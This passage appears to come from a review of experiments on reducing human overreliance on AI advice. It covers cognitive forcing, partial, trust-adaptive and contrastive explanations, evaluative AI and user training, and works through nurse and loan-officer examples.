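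| | No AI | Suggestions shown immediately | Forcing designs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right ingredient, all meals | 42% | 56% | 57% |
| Right ingredient when the AI was wrong | 49% | 8% | 27% |
| AI's wrong ingredient accepted | – | 64% | 48% |

The three forcing designs significantly reduced overreliance and did not differ significantly from one another. But when the AI was wrong, people who used them still did much worse than people without AI.

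Overall accuracy did not improve either. The AI was wrong for a quarter of the meals, and the averages imply that accuracy on the meals it got right fell from about 72% to 67%. People who thought harder apparently rejected some right suggestions along with the wrong ones. The fall could be due to chance, but if accuracy on each kind of meal changed by the same amount with an AI that was right 90% of the time, the forcing designs would lower overall accuracy by almost three points.

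Buçinca and colleagues also describe a trade-off between how well a design works and how much people like it. Participants found the forcing designs significantly more complex (2.95 out of 5, against 2.64), but did not find the task harder or trust the AI significantly less. The better evidence for a trade-off is that people tended to do best on the AI's mistakes when they liked and trusted the system least, though this is a correlation.

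The researchers then compared people with high and low need for cognition, which is how much someone enjoys effortful thinking. In the high group, forcing designs reduced acceptance of wrong ingredients from 77% to 57%. In the low group, acceptance fell from 50% to 37%, but this drop was not statistically significant. Buçinca and colleagues conclude that the designs mostly benefited the high group and could widen the gap between users.

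That conclusion depends on the measure. When the AI was wrong, both groups became better at finding the right ingredient, by 21 and 17 points. Only the first group improved significantly at the whole task, which also included choosing the best replacement. That group also liked and trusted the forcing designs less than immediate suggestions, while the other group rated the two about equally.

Answering first only partly protects people from the AI's mistakes. Chen, Luo and Sra (2025), in *Engaging with AI*, had 108 people answer 20 questions each about planning meals for diabetes. Everyone answered alone before seeing the AI's answer. In 203 cases, a participant had the right answer and then saw a wrong one from the AI. In 94 of those cases, the participant gave up the right answer.

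Each participant then saw one of six kinds of additional support. Questions that prompted them to reflect on the AI's answer did not significantly improve accuracy, and neither did asking them how confident they were. Chen and colleagues suggest that the questions took too much effort, but with only 18 people per group, the study could have been too small to detect a moderate benefit.

A pause also gives the user no new information about the task, so it cannot by itself correct a false belief. A loan officer who wrongly believes that frequent job changes make applicants risky will still believe it after a ten-second pause. Having to record a decision first might even make the officer more reluctant to change it, but neither experiment tested what people believed afterwards.

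### Partial explanations

Another way to make people think is to leave out part of the explanation. *Cognitive Forcing for Better Decision-Making* (2025) reports two experiments on this. In one, 264 people looked for the shortest path through a network whose connections had different lengths. In the other, 210 people corrected spelling and grammar in short texts. Participants saw an AI's suggestion with no explanation, a partial explanation or a full one.

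Partial explanations significantly reduced overreliance compared with no explanation, but full explanations worked better. People who enjoy effortful thinking benefited more than others from explanations and from some of the forcing designs.

The full explanations may have done better because people can check a path or a spelling once they have the relevant information. Suppose an AI recommends a path with five connections and gets the length of one wrong. If the explanation shows only three lengths and the user checks only those, the user has at most a 60% chance of finding the mistake. The user could look up the other two lengths, but that would use up the time the shorter explanation saved.

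Leaving features out of an explanation could also allow false beliefs. If a loan officer sees only the three largest of twelve feature scores, the officer may assume that job changes were the fourth most important. A full list would show that job changes hardly mattered, but the officer would have to read it.

### Explanations that depend on the user's trust

A pause or an extra explanation wastes time when the user would have made a good decision anyway. Srinivasan and Thomason (2026), in *Adjust for Trust*, tried to add them only when users trusted the AI unusually little or unusually much. Laypeople answered science questions, and doctors diagnosed patients from written descriptions. Each person worked through 30 cases. Participants first answered alone, then saw a simulated AI's answer and confidence, and made a final decision. Afterward they learned the right answer and rated their trust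 in the AI from 0 to 10.

Doctors' trust in the AI predicted whether they then accepted its diagnoses. When their trust was high, they accepted 26% of the AI's wrong diagnoses that conflicted with their own, compared with 8% when it was lower. When their trust was low, they rejected 68% of the correct ones, compared with 40% otherwise.

In the adaptive version, users whose trust was below 5 saw reasons for the AI's answer, and users whose trust was above 8 saw reasons it might be wrong. The researchers report that the supporting reasons reduced inappropriate reliance by up to 38% when trust was low, and the opposing reasons improved accuracy by up to 20% when trust was high. Inappropriate reliance is the share of wrong answers accepted plus the share of right answers rejected. Both figures cover only the low-trust and high-trust moments when the user and the AI had disagreed at first.

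Srinivasan and Thomason repeated the science experiment with a real language model, LLaMA-3.1-8B, and 30 people in each of two groups.

| | No adaptation | Adapted to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy when trust was low or high | 58.4% | 67.8% |
| Right answers rejected when trust was low | 65.1% | 44.4% |
| Wrong answers accepted when trust was high | 56.4% | 42.4% |

Showing these explanations all the time worked less well. Doctors who always saw reasons for the AI's answer made less accurate decisions than doctors who never saw any.

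Some of the benefit may have come from slowing people down, because participants who saw reasons for the AI's answer had to wait 15 seconds before deciding. In a separate test with science questions, a 10-second wait without an explanation also reduced overreliance when trust was high. When trust was low, a 10-second message that the AI was thinking did not help, so delay probably does not explain the whole effect.

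The results for moments of low or high trust have another weakness, because the explanations could change people's trust and those moments may therefore have involved different kinds of people in each group. The researchers largely avoided this problem by also comparing the groups across all cases in which the user and the AI initially disagreed, whatever the user's trust. The adaptive explanations still helped in almost all of these comparisons, but reasons against the AI's answer helped less than they had when trust was high.

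This design also needs information that few workplaces have. Users had to rate their trust after every case, and they could base the rating on the right answer they had just seen. Srinivasan and Thomason tried to estimate trust from the record of earlier cases instead. Their best estimate correlated with the ratings at only 0.51, and none of their methods reliably identified moments of low or high trust.

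A system can measure a user's trust accurately and still not know whether the AI deserves it. A user may distrust an AI because it has just been wrong five times in a row, and showing that user more arguments for its answers could do harm. Srinivasan and Thomason suggest that future systems compare the user's trust with the AI's actual accuracy. They also warn that developers could use the same technique to manipulate people.

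### Explanations aimed at a likely misconception

Most explanations give reasons only for the AI's answer, so users who expected a different answer have to work out what was wrong with their own. *Contrastive Explanations That Anticipate Human Misconceptions Can Improve Human Decision-Making Skills* (Buçinca, Swaroop and colleagues, 2024) tested explanations that compare the AI's answer with the one a person would probably have chosen.

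Their 628 participants picked the best of seven types of exercise for fictional people. One was Natalie, a retired 62-year-old who wants to build muscle and become more flexible. Many people would choose resistance training for her, but the AI recommended pilates, explaining that resistance training may build more muscle but pilates does more for flexibility. The researchers predicted the common choice with a simple model trained on the choices of other laypeople.

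Participants answered five questions alone, 14 with help and five more alone. The AI was right on 10 of the 14.

| Support | Accuracy with support | Wrong AI answers accepted | Accuracy afterwards, alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | about 30% | – | 32% |
| Reasons for the AI's choice | 58% | 58% | 39% |
| Comparison with the predicted choice | 56% | 58% | 47% |
| Comparison with the person's own choice | 57% | 59% | 43% |

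People who saw comparisons with the predicted choice did significantly better on a test afterwards than people who saw only reasons for the AI's choice (p = 0.02). Few other results show people learning something useful about a task from an explanation. But the gain was less than half a question out of five, and the test came immediately after the practice.

The comparisons did not reduce overreliance, possibly because of how the AI made mistakes. When it was wrong, it recommended the exercise that laypeople were most likely to choose by mistake, and the explanation compared that exercise with an even worse one. So the explanation supported the misconception it was supposed to correct. A real system could do the same whenever it makes a mistake that people commonly make.

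The design also depends on guessing the user's belief. Accuracy afterwards was 47% when the explanation compared the AI's choice with the exercise the user was predicted to choose, and 41% when it used a random exercise instead. The difference was not quite significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.09), so the benefit of predicting the belief is plausible but not established. Buçinca and colleagues expect a model of each individual to work better, but an employer would need a record of the decisions that person made without AI to build one.

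Asking people for their own choice first removes the need to predict it. In this experiment, though, asking did not improve learning more than predicting did, and it left participants feeling less competent and less in control. It did not reduce overreliance either. The researchers suspect that explaining why the AI's choice was better than the person's own was too persuasive. Participants did not find any version significantly more demanding than the others.

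### Evidence without a recommendation

An AI system can also help users decide without recommending an answer. In *Explainable AI is Dead, Long Live Explainable AI!* (2023), Tim Miller proposed a design called evaluative AI, in which users choose which options to examine and the system shows the evidence for and against each. A doctor who suspects pneumonia could check what supports or contradicts that diagnosis, then do the same for heart failure. The system might rule out unlikely options, but it would not have to name the best one.

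Le, Miller and colleagues (2024), in *Towards the New XAI*, tested a simple version with 302 people, who judged whether houses would sell for a low, medium or high price. The researchers calculated how strongly each feature of a house supported each price:

weight of evidence = log [P(feature if the price is high) ÷ P(feature if the price is not high)]

If 60% of high-priced houses are new but only 20% of other houses are, being new has a weight of log 3 for a high price. A positive weight is evidence for a high price, and a negative weight is evidence against one.

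Each participant judged 12 houses, and the model was wrong about half of them. For participants who did not see the model's answer, the table shows how often they happened to choose the same price.

| Shown to participants | Same answer when the model was wrong | Different answer when it was right | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recommendation and evidence for it | 73.9% | 17.8% | 17.9 min |
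| Evidence for the model's answer, with the answer hidden | 54.2% | 41.3% | 18.6 min |
| Evidence for and against all three prices | 53.3% | 24.4% | 18.1 min |

Showing people evidence on all three prices instead of a recommendation made them much less likely to repeat the model's mistakes but somewhat more likely to miss its right answers. They took no more time, and their estimates were slightly more accurate overall.

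The overall benefit depends on how often the model is right. Evidence on all three prices helped people avoid 20.6 more wrong answers per 100 and cost them 6.6 right answers per 100. If the model is right with probability p, the two effects balance when

6.6 × p = 20.6 × (1 − p)

which gives p ≈ 76%. With a more accurate model, people would do better with the recommendation. The true threshold is lower when there are three options, because someone who avoids the model's wrong answer may still choose the other wrong one. If that happens half the time, the threshold is about 61%.

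This may help explain why a second experiment found no benefit. In *An Empirical Examination of the Evaluative AI Framework*, Kornowicz (2024) asked 375 people in Germany to estimate the probability that each of four strangers earned more than the median income. The AI was right about 75% of the time, close to the threshold for a task with two options. On average, people who could open evidence for and against scored worst and people who saw only a recommendation scored best, but the differences between the groups were not statistically significant.

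People who could open the evidence also spent longer on each case, at 52 seconds compared with 41 seconds for those who saw only the recommendation. They did not report a significantly higher workload, but *What Does Explainable AI Mean in Practice?* (2025) warns that this approach demands more effort and that people may prefer a simple recommendation.

Letting people choose what to read could strengthen false beliefs if they read only what supports those beliefs. Kornowicz saw little sign of this. Of the 91 people with evidence buttons, 63% opened both sides for every case, usually opening the second within seconds of the first, though they may not have weighed the two equally.

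Evidence can also work as a recommendation when it all points the same way. For one house in the experiment by Le and colleagues, all the evidence supported a medium price, and everyone in a follow-up group who saw it chose medium, although the right answer was high. Hiding the model's answer did not help, because people could infer it from the evidence.

### Training users

Training takes time before the work starts rather than during each case. Alami found that training people with the AI's explanations as they worked could match traditional guided training in improving performance and calibrating trust. That would save time, since it needs no separate course.

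The content of the training seems to matter. According to Blanchard and colleagues, the standard warning that ChatGPT can make mistakes did not change how medical students used its diagnostic advice. In another experiment, measures that drew attention to sources made people more sceptical of AI in general but did not reduce the influence of particular false claims. Telling users where a system tends to fail looks more promising, but few experiments have tested this.

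Specific information about a system's mistakes helps people decide what to check. Suppose a bank's system makes ten mistakes in 100 applications, and six of them are among the 20 self-employed applicants. An officer with time to check 20 applications could find up to six mistakes by choosing the self-employed applicants. With only a general warning that the system makes mistakes, the officer would have to choose at random and would find about two.

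However, this advice may lead the officer to stop looking at the other 80 applications, where the system makes four mistakes. If an update changes where the system fails, the advice will also leave the officer with a false belief about it. The bank would have to keep measuring the system's mistakes and retrain its staff when the pattern changes.

### The same interface for a triage nurse and a loan officer

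None of these experiments compared the same design in a fast job and a slow one, so the following example is untested design reasoning. A triage nurse has 30 seconds to decide how urgently each patient needs a doctor, and a loan officer has 20 minutes for each application. Both must enter their own decision before the interface shows them the AI's answer, with evidence for and against it, and then wait ten seconds before they can confirm.

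Over 120 cases, the 10-second waits add up to 20 minutes. The officer handles those cases over a 40-hour week, so he or she loses less than 1% of it. The nurse would normally see 120 patients in an hour. If she already needs the full 30 seconds for each, she now sees 90, which leaves 30 unseen at the end of the hour.

The officer can also investigate a doubt. If the evidence against a loan includes an unpaid debt, the officer can open the file and phone the applicant to find out whether the debt is real. But a nurse who begins to doubt the AI after 28 seconds has to choose between two answers without any new information. She may reject a right answer as easily as a wrong one, as people in the meal experiment seem to have done.

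A single line such as "urgent: oxygen 88%" would probably work better for the nurse, because she can compare it with the monitor at a glance. But the line can't reveal a symptom that the AI overlooked, so the hospital could add a pause only when the AI rates a patient as less urgent than the nurse does. If this happens six times an hour, the pauses take up one minute of that hour. The nurse would still have to enter her own rating for every patient, which adds little work if the hospital already requires it.

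For the officer, a single line would leave out too much. Evidence for and against the loan might take three minutes to read, 15% of the time available. The bank may also have years of decisions the officer made without AI, and could use them to check whether the officer gives too much weight to job changes. An explanation could then address that belief directly.

Explanations that depend on the user's trust would be hard to use in either job. The nurse has no time to rate her trust between patients. The loan officer has time, but will not know for years whether a borrower repays, and will never know whether a rejected applicant would have repaid.

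The officer's 20 minutes help only if the bank gives the officer a reason to use them. Vasconcelos and colleagues found that people overrely on AI less when being right pays more. An officer whose bonus depends on the number of applications processed may confirm the AI's answer as soon as the ten seconds are over.
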